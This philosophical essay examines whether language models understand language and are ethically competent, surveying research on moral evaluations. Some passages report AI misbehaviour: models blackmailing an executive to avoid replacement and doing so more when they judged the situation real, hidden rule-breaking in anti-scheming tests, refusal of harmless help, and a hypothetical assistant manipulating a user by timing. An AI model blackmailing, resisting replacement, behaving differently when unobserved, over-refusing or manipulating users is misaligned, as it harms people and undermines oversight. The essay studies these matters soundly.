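Mahowald and colleagues suggested that models would need, or at least benefit from, separate machinery for language and thought, whether engineers built it in or it emerged during training. They accepted that a system without this separation could in principle behave the same way. Humans may have the separation largely because of their history, since our ancestors could presumably find food and judge their rivals long before they could talk. By contrast, a language model's first training adjusts all its layers together to predict text, and those layers all read and change the same lists of numbers. This process doesn't require separate parts for choosing a verb and for working out who has the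 keys.

Gurnee and colleagues found a kind of separation between fluent writing and reasoning, but it differs from the one in the brain. They gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. When they suppressed the word patterns generally, the model could still write fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning. Severe aphasia takes away the ability to use sentences but can leave reasoning largely intact. In these models, reasoning needs the states most closely connected with saying particular words, while fluent writing can do without them.

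### What the theories of thought imply

Davidson would have asked whether an interpreter could make sense of a model as having beliefs, including beliefs about its own mistakes. Models often produce sentences such as "I was wrong", which Arthur, the speechless superdog, could not do. Cappelen and Dever (2025), whose view Millière and Buckner discuss, think such conversation is good enough evidence that models have beliefs. They argue that people routinely say, and mean literally, that a model answered their question, and that only something with beliefs and intentions can answer.

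When a model outputs "I was mistaken", it may be repeating a pattern from the many texts in which people admit mistakes, so the admission is weaker evidence than the same words from a child. Researchers have therefore looked inside models for a state that marks statements as true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found that detectors trained to find this state in one set of statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. The detectors had apparently picked up something that often goes with truth, such as being a simple, positive sentence. Either the models have no general way of marking truth, or the method failed to find it.

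In "Turing's Test" (1990), Davidson also objected that someone who only reads a machine's typed answers can't tell what its words are about, because she can't see how it responds to the things around it. A model that operates a computer partly meets this objection. If a user and the model are both looking at a form on a screen, and the model clicks "Delete" when the user asked for "Save", they have a shared object and a mistake to talk about, which resembles triangulation. But showing that the model understands its mistake as a mistake is as hard as it was with the vervets.

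Brandom's parrot squawks "That's red" without knowing what follows from it. A current model easily passes that part of the test, since it can say that scarlet things are red and that red things aren't green. The other part is taking on a commitment that others can hold the speaker to. Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* distinguishes responding to norms from owning them. A model that says Paris is the capital of France will accept that Paris is therefore in France, and will adjust its answer when someone corrects it. In Leighton's view, this makes it a real participant in linguistic practice, but not one responsible for what it says.

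This distinction fits the way people use models. If a model gives a traveller the wrong time for her train, she can make it withdraw the claim, but she will complain to the company, and the model may tell the next traveller the same thing. Software that stores notes between conversations could stop the model from repeating the error, but it is less clear what would make the model responsible for it. Leighton also assumes that models have no beliefs or intentions, which Cappelen and Dever deny. The argument therefore shows that something without a mind could take part in linguistic practice, but it does less to show that models are examples of this.

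For Wittgenstein, words have their meaning within a form of life, the shared activities and reactions in which people use them. How much this counts against a model depends on the word. A child learns to say "it hurts" in place of crying, but a model has never cried, so when it writes "I'm in pain" it uses the words without the reactions that gave them their point. Using "prime number" correctly, by contrast, consists largely in calculating and proving, which a model does with mathematicians when it helps them prove a new theorem. "Wednesday" falls somewhere in between. A model can work out that a man due on Wednesday will arrive in two days, and send his wife a reminder on the day, but it doesn't wait for him in the meantime.

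The last demand is that words be tied to perception. Millière and Buckner trace it to a problem Stevan Harnad raised in 1990. Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone would only be led from one set of unknown symbols to another. Bender and Koller (2020) argued on similar grounds that a system that learns only from the form of texts can't learn what they mean.

One reply is that people, too, use many words without having perceived what they stand for. Someone who knows only that Richard Feynman was a physicist still refers to Feynman when using the name, because that use goes back through other speakers to people who met him. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue that a model's words could refer in the same way if the model belongs to the linguistic community. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reply instead that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful without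 any object to point at, and that their meaning comes from their connections with other concepts, which a model can learn from text.

Neither reply shows that a model understands its words. The man who knows only that Feynman was a physicist can refer to him but understands very little about him. Connections between concepts may also not be enough for understanding a word like "red", which people learn partly by looking.

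Mollo and Millière (2025) suggest that whether a model represents the world depends on whether training selects its internal states for getting the world right. Training a model to predict text doesn't clearly do this, since texts contain plenty of errors, but later training that rewards accurate answers might. In their view, cameras and bodies are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to represent the world. This is plausible for facts that raters can check, such as the number of legs on a spider. But raters reward what they believe to be accurate, so the training will favour any mistake they share. A model with a camera could sometimes detect such a mistake, provided it had been trained to give more weight to what the camera shows than to what people say.

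## Are language models that speak well about ethics ethically competent?

Raters can look up how many legs a spider has, but not whether a woman should tell her sister that their father has changed his will. Even so, a current model will usually give her sensible advice. It may suggest that she first ask her father whether he wants to keep the change private, and point out how her sister would feel if she learned of it at the funeral. Someone impressed by such advice could argue as follows:

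1. Language models have mastered ordinary language.
2. Ordinary language includes ethical words such as "cruel" and "fair", so models have mastered those too.
3. Mastering ethical words brings with it a sensitivity to what matters ethically.
4. Anything with this sensitivity will judge and act competently.
5. So language models are ethically competent.

The best models have nearly mastered language, though there is some doubt about whether they have mastered words such as "pain" and "red". They also seem to have learned how people use ethical words. In *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) argue that a child learns "fairness" by connecting it with effort, reward and norms of behaviour, and that a network forms similar clusters of connections when it learns to predict text. They conclude that a model already grasps morality "in concept" before anyone trains it to behave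 well.

But the text that models learn from includes slaveholders' letters as well as abolitionists' speeches. A network that can continue both has learned how each group used "just", and nothing in that task favours the abolitionists' use. Pock and colleagues themselves describe a society's shared meanings as full of contradictions. So models may well have mastered ethical words, but only in a sense that doesn't determine what they will do with them.

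Crary and McDowell tried to show that such mastery brings sensitivity, but their arguments don't rule out an outsider who applies "cruel" accurately but doesn't care about cruelty. The last premise is also doubtful, since EVR discussed dilemmas well yet made disastrous decisions. Researchers can test both premises on models, but good answers alone are weak evidence for either.

### Performance and competence

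Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguish moral performance from moral competence in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*. Performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, and competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Suppose a hospital asks a model which of two patients should receive a kidney, and the model names the one who has waited longer and is the better match. It may have chosen her for those reasons, or because the prompt mentioned her first. Both explanations fit that answer, but they predict different answers if the prompt lists the patients in the other order.

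The difference matters because the hospital will use the model on patients nobody has tested it on. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the magazine of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, the group thinks competence is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale. The group gives several reasons why right answers can mislead.

A language model may have already seen an ethical question that it is asked, because published dilemmas and commentary on them are widely available online. Researchers therefore need new cases in which the familiar answer is wrong. In one case researchers have proposed, artificial insemination makes a father his child's half-brother as well. A model that matched this case to familiar discussions of incest might condemn it, although no relatives have had sex.

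A model's answer may also depend on the format of the question. In one study the group cites, models gave substantially different and sometimes opposite answers to the same question, depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

A competent model's verdict should also change when morally relevant details change, and not when irrelevant ones do. Lying to one's husband is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects his surprise party, and it doesn't matter whether it is Monday or Tuesday. Researchers can test for this by varying such details one at a time. Finally, norms differ between cultures, so an answer that is appropriate in one place may not be in another. The group doesn't think a clever test can solve that problem.

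Most existing tests measure only performance. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations of models' ethical abilities from 2020 to 2025. All but one asked for verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with a reference answer, such as the majority view of paid raters. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people often disagree, as the sisters did about moving their mother. They would rather test whether a model stays within the range of reasonable views, supports its verdicts with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes only understandable mistakes.

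About half the evaluations also asked the model to justify its verdict, but none checked whether the justification had led to the verdict. MINT Lab's research survey, *Language Model Moral Competence*, describes a study that gives some reason to doubt that it had. The study covered 640 versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people by sacrificing one. Models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before answering and more to consequences when they explained their answers afterwards, so the explanations were a poor record of the reasoning. People aren't always better, as the shoppers with the stockings showed, but a model's fluent justification doesn't prove that it judged for the right reasons.

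People's preferences are also an unreliable guide to whether a model is ethically competent. In a 2024 study by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues, people compared ten pairs of answers to moral questions, with one answer in each pair from a university student and the other from ChatGPT, and generally rated the model's reasoning higher. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this to the model's writing style. People may rate a polished paragraph above a student's hurried sentence even if both make the same point.

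### Do models notice what matters?

To judge whether the owner is being fair with the tip jar, a cook first has to notice what he is doing with it while she is busy with orders. Snoswell and colleagues found only one evaluation in which models had to extract the relevant facts from a raw stream of information. In nearly all the others, whoever wrote the case had already left out almost everything that didn't matter. The researchers compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%.

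Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested whether this makes models look better than they are. For each case, they asked six models from 2024 and early 2025 to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they matter, reach a conclusion, and say what further information would help. Members of the public answered the same questions, and the researchers picked the best human answer to each case. Other people then compared pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them.

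The first experiment used 12 cases from published collections and 590 judges. No model's answers were significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five tasks, and four of the six models did better at identifying relevant features. For the second experiment, the researchers took 12 cases from an unpublished collection, removed morally loaded words and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. This experiment had 586 judges, and professional philosophers also answered the questions.

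The researchers gave each model a score, β, with the score of the human answers set at zero. The chance that judges prefer a model's answer to the human one is then

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta}}$$

A score of 0.33 therefore means the model wins about 58% of the time. The table converts the published scores for identifying relevant features into win rates.

| Model | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant detail |
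|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The researchers call this a striking reversal, but even the weakest model still won two in five comparisons against answers they had selected for quality. The cause of the change is also hard to tell, because the second experiment used different cases, different human writers and mostly British judges instead of mostly North American ones. A cleaner test would use the same cases with and without the irrelevant detail. The philosophers did no better than the public, which may mean that philosophical training doesn't help people notice what matters, or that the judges couldn't tell when it had helped.

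Seth Lazar, who worked on both of these papers, has since run something like the cleaner test. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he describes how his group generated more than 4,000 cases and kept the best 1,000. Models listed the relevant features of each case in its plain form, and again after the researchers had added irrelevant details, a surrounding conversation or other distractions. The two lists largely agreed for the leading models, though the additions badly confused a very small model. Lazar says that noticing what matters in a written case "basically seems solved" on this test, but acknowledges that the test may be too easy.

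The test compares a model's second list with its first, so a model that left out the same thing both times would pass. It shows that irrelevant detail no longer distracts the best models, which answers the main worry from the earlier experiment, but it doesn't show that their lists were right.

A team of researchers and philosophers created MoReBench, a set of 1,000 cases with detailed criteria for a good analysis of each. According to MINT Lab, models met an average of 77.5% of the criteria about avoiding harm, but only 41.5% of those about logical reasoning. Lazar and a colleague suspected that the comparison was unfair, because the philosophers had written criteria while the models had written analyses. When they gave models the same instructions as the philosophers, the models' criteria matched the experts' by as much as 89%. So models seem able to list what a good analysis should contain,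 even if they leave some of it out when they write one.

All these cases are still short texts about something that somebody already thought worth writing down. Suppose the restaurant owner has a model prepare the payroll, without asking it about fairness, and the thousands of entries include regular transfers from the staff tips to his own account. Noticing that the transfers matter would be much better evidence of sensitivity than analysing a paragraph about them. Lazar's group has tried to get closer to this by having models analyse 190 short first-person videos, but he draws no firm conclusion because there were no human answers to compare the results with.

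A competent judge must also notice when she doesn't know enough. The cook could misjudge the owner if she didn't know that the waiters had agreed to pay for the glasses. Only three of the 69 evaluations tested whether models recognise that they need more information. In the second experiment by Kilov and colleagues, judges thought that Gemini 1.5 Flash did this better than members of the public did, although it was worse at picking out the relevant facts it already had.

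### Do irrelevant changes alter the verdict?

*Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, 2025) reports that language models can answer no both when asked whether to do something and when asked whether to refrain from doing it. A model with this bias might say no to a woman who asks whether she should report a colleague for inflating his expenses, and also say no if she asks whether she should keep quiet about it.

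Researchers first compared several models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models' answers were more altruistic than people's when self-interest conflicted with the common good. When breaking a moral rule would do more good than harm, the models' answers favoured doing nothing more strongly than people's did. In a second study, with 474 people, the researchers reworded the questions so that "yes" sometimes meant acting and sometimes meant not acting. Most of the models leaned towards "no" whatever it meant, but people didn't. A third study found the same biases in everyday dilemmas from an internet forum. The researchers compared models with and without the later stages of training, and traced the biases to the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot.

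Small changes to a prompt can change a model's moral judgements. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes tests on scenarios in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups of people. Changing only how the prompt labelled the options altered which lives the models appeared to value. MINT Lab cites another study in which leading models of 2024 gave the same verdict on differently worded versions of a dilemma only 60% to 80% of the time.

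People are sensitive to wording too. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people chose to save 200 out of 600 lives for certain, but most rejected the same option when it was described as letting 400 people die. So a model can be somewhat inconsistent and still be as competent as a typical adult. But a model's tendency to say "no" is harder to excuse than a person's reaction to the thought of 400 deaths, because it has nothing to do with what is at stake.

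These models are now one or two generations old, and Lazar's test with distractions gives some reason to think that newer ones are steadier. But it measured which features the models listed, not their verdicts. A second study by his group suggests that consistency is still a weakness. The researchers took 100 statements and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. One set might run from saving one bird to saving a thousand. A model chose between each version and 30 unrelated alternatives, 20 times for every pair. A model that ranks saving a thousand birds above saving ten should be at least as likely to choose the thousand as the ten when the alternative is the same.

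The best models' choices fitted this pattern 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 10% for a model that had only learned to predict text. Yet when researchers asked directly which version of a statement was better, the models gave the expected order about 97% of the time. They could rank the options but didn't reliably apply the ranking when they were also offered something else. Their choices were more consistent on subjects that resembled the material developers use to train models' values. Lazar suspects that this training gives a model a stable character only for such subjects, but his group hasn't yet tested this.

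### Saying and doing

Lazar distinguishes recognising reasons from being disposed to act on them, and says that his group has mostly studied the former. The case of EVR shows why we can't infer one from the other. Even in what a model says, the general principles it endorses may have little influence on its verdicts about particular cases. MINT Lab describes a 2024 study that gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 one questionnaire about abstract values and another about how wrong particular acts were. Answers to the first explained 17% to 38% of the variation in answers to the second among people, but 1% to 10% for the models.

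Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025) tested conduct more directly in *Agentic Misalignment*. They gave 16 models from several developers control of email accounts at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model found messages showing that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of trials, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical, then attempted it anyway. Telling models not to behave this way reduced the blackmail but didn't eliminate it.

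The scenario was contrived, since it left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced, and the affair was an obvious hint about how the story should continue. The models may only have been completing a thriller, as a defender could argue, but that would hardly reassure an executive whose email a model could access. In a further test, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the trials where it wrote that the situation was real, and in only 7% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. A model may therefore behave worse outside a test than in one.

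Models can also fail in the opposite direction, by obeying rules that deserve no obedience. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked models to help people get round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed without authority. Helping would have harmed nobody. As Lazar describes the results, OpenAI's models refused at almost the same high rate for good and bad rules, and Grok tended to help in both cases. Claude and Gemini were better at distinguishing good rules from bad ones. He blames the way developers train models to follow rules, not an inability to see that a rule is absurd.

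Hare would say that a model which writes that blackmail is unethical and then attempts it is using "unethical" in inverted commas. His critics would point to people who are too tired or depressed to act on a sincere judgement, but that explanation is hard to apply to a model. Perhaps, as Snoswell and colleagues suggest, a model isn't an integrated individual in the way a person is, so whatever produces its ethical remarks may have little control over its actions. On either view, the premise that sensitivity is enough for competent conduct is false of at least some models in the cases where it matters most.

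### Building on the ordinary meaning of "good"

Developers could replace ethical words with precise rules, but Anthropic has largely chosen not to. In January 2026 it published a document called a constitution, which describes the character it wants its model Claude to have and which it uses in training. Anthropic explains there that by "good", "wise" or "ethical" it usually means whatever these words ordinarily mean, and it leaves philosophers to work out what, if anything, makes ethical claims true.

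Anthropic says it cares more about Claude's ethical practice than about its theorising. Many people with no interest in moral theory handle real situations wisely, and this is the skill Anthropic most wants Claude to have. It hopes Claude will weigh many considerations quickly and sensibly while deciding what to do. This fits Ryle's view that people could be intelligent in practice before anyone had stated the principles.

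Lazar gives the main argument for this approach. Models that act on people's behalf will meet far more situations than anyone can list, and interpreting any list of rules requires understanding what the rules are for. He also suspects that this approach contributed to the success of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, but this is little more than a guess because so many other things could explain that success.

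Anthropic's constitution for Claude supplements ordinary ethical words with a short list of things Claude must never do. It also asks Claude to give priority to not undermining human oversight, even over its other ethical judgements, and to suspect its own reasoning if that reasoning leads to a conclusion in serious conflict with values that most people share. These precautions make sense only if Claude's grasp of "good" might be faulty.

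Some evidence suggests that training with ordinary ethical words works. Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, trained models on a single principle, roughly that they should do what is best for humanity. The largest models stopped expressing an interest in power, even though the principle didn't mention it. We would expect this result if the models had already learned from text much of what people mean by "best for humanity". More detailed principles gave better control over particular kinds of harm. But the researchers measured what the models said, and a model can say it has no interest in power and still try to get it.

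Two other studies measured actions. MINT Lab describes an experiment by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) in which programs played text adventure games. A language model that had learned to recognise immoral acts steered the programs away from them, reducing immoral behaviour by 39% without lowering their scores. The moral knowledge came from outside the programs playing the games.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about written principles against deception and hidden actions before it acted. In tests unlike those it had trained on, the share of trials with hidden rule-breaking fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the trained model also remarked more often that it was probably being tested, and it misbehaved less when it did so, so part of the improvement may have come from better detection of tests.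 The result is encouraging about what reasoning from principles can do, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

### The same examples and a different "honest"

In an example of Wittgenstein's, a pupil taught to add 2 continues the series correctly up to 1000 and then writes 1004. A model taught an ethical word from examples might also learn a different rule from the one its developers intended. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 answers that raters have marked as honest or dishonest. The model might learn to avoid creating false impressions, or only those that a rater would detect. The examples can't favour the first rule over the second, because raters mark any deception they miss as honest. The rules differ only when a deception would go undetected, which is when the company most needs the model to be honest.

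More examples from the same raters wouldn't help. A written definition wouldn't settle the matter either, since the model would have to interpret "false impression" too. The company could look inside the network for a state that corresponds to honesty, but it would have to use examples to find it, and might find something that merely accompanies honesty in those examples. Something like this happened with the truth detectors that failed on negated statements.

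Some evidence suggests that models extend moral concepts by superficial resemblance. In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to identify the moral value at stake in short descriptions of behaviour. It soon learned the training examples almost perfectly but did much worse on new ones. Larger training sets helped little or not at all, although they helped a great deal when the task was telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. Liu and colleagues argue that situations in the same moral category can have little in common on the surface, so a model does well only when it has seen something similar.

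But the study's own example raises a doubt about its labels, because throwing a child out of his own birthday party and hiding cannabis use from one's mother are both labelled as subverting authority. Many people wouldn't have guessed that either. The model was also tiny by current standards, so the study shows how a model can fail to extend a concept, but not how today's models extend concepts.

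The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks there may often be no uniquely correct way to extend a concept. People who agree on most moral questions may disagree about using pigs in medical experiments, and their existing practice may not settle who is right. They can still care a great deal that the question is answered by their own ways of reflecting, even if they couldn't say exactly what those ways are. If so, teaching a model ethics is more like raising a child in a particular culture than like teaching it mathematics.

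One reply to the whole worry is that it proves too much, because it applies equally to children. Every child learns "honest" from a limited number of examples, and most grow up to use it normally. Wittgenstein thought that people can follow rules, and that they go on in the same way because they share natural reactions, receive similar training and live among others who correct them. Models also get plenty of training and correction, and they learn from text written by people who share those reactions, so it would be surprising if none of this shaped how they use ethical words.

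The reply works well against the idea that models are as likely to learn a bizarre concept as an ordinary one, but it is less reassuring about unfamiliar situations. When two people have agreed about honesty in a hundred cases, their common humanity is a further reason to expect them to agree about the next. With a model, we have much less to go on beyond those hundred cases. Lazar found that models choose less consistently on subjects far from their training, which is a reason for caution even if his explanation proves wrong.

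Carlsmith instead replies that a model's concept doesn't have to match ours everywhere. He imagines a model that cares about "schmonesty", which differs slightly from honesty. Such a model may still act honestly in every case that comes up. The worst things a model could do, such as killing people or lying about its own aims, aren't borderline cases, and when a case is borderline the model can often ask. It also matters that the model avoids dishonesty rather than trying to be as honest as possible, because pushing a concept to its limit tends to produce strange cases.

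This seems right about most of what models now do, but asking people for guidance works only if the model doesn't improperly influence their answers. Carlsmith therefore worries most about the concept of manipulation. Suppose an assistant finds that its user accepts more of its suggestions late at night, and begins to save the doubtful ones until then. Everything it tells her is true. People learned the word "manipulative" mainly from advertisers, charmers and demanding relatives, none of whom had hourly records of a person's moods over the past year. If the model applies the word in a way that excludes its timing, the user ought to correct it, but she will probably agree with the model if it asks her late at night.
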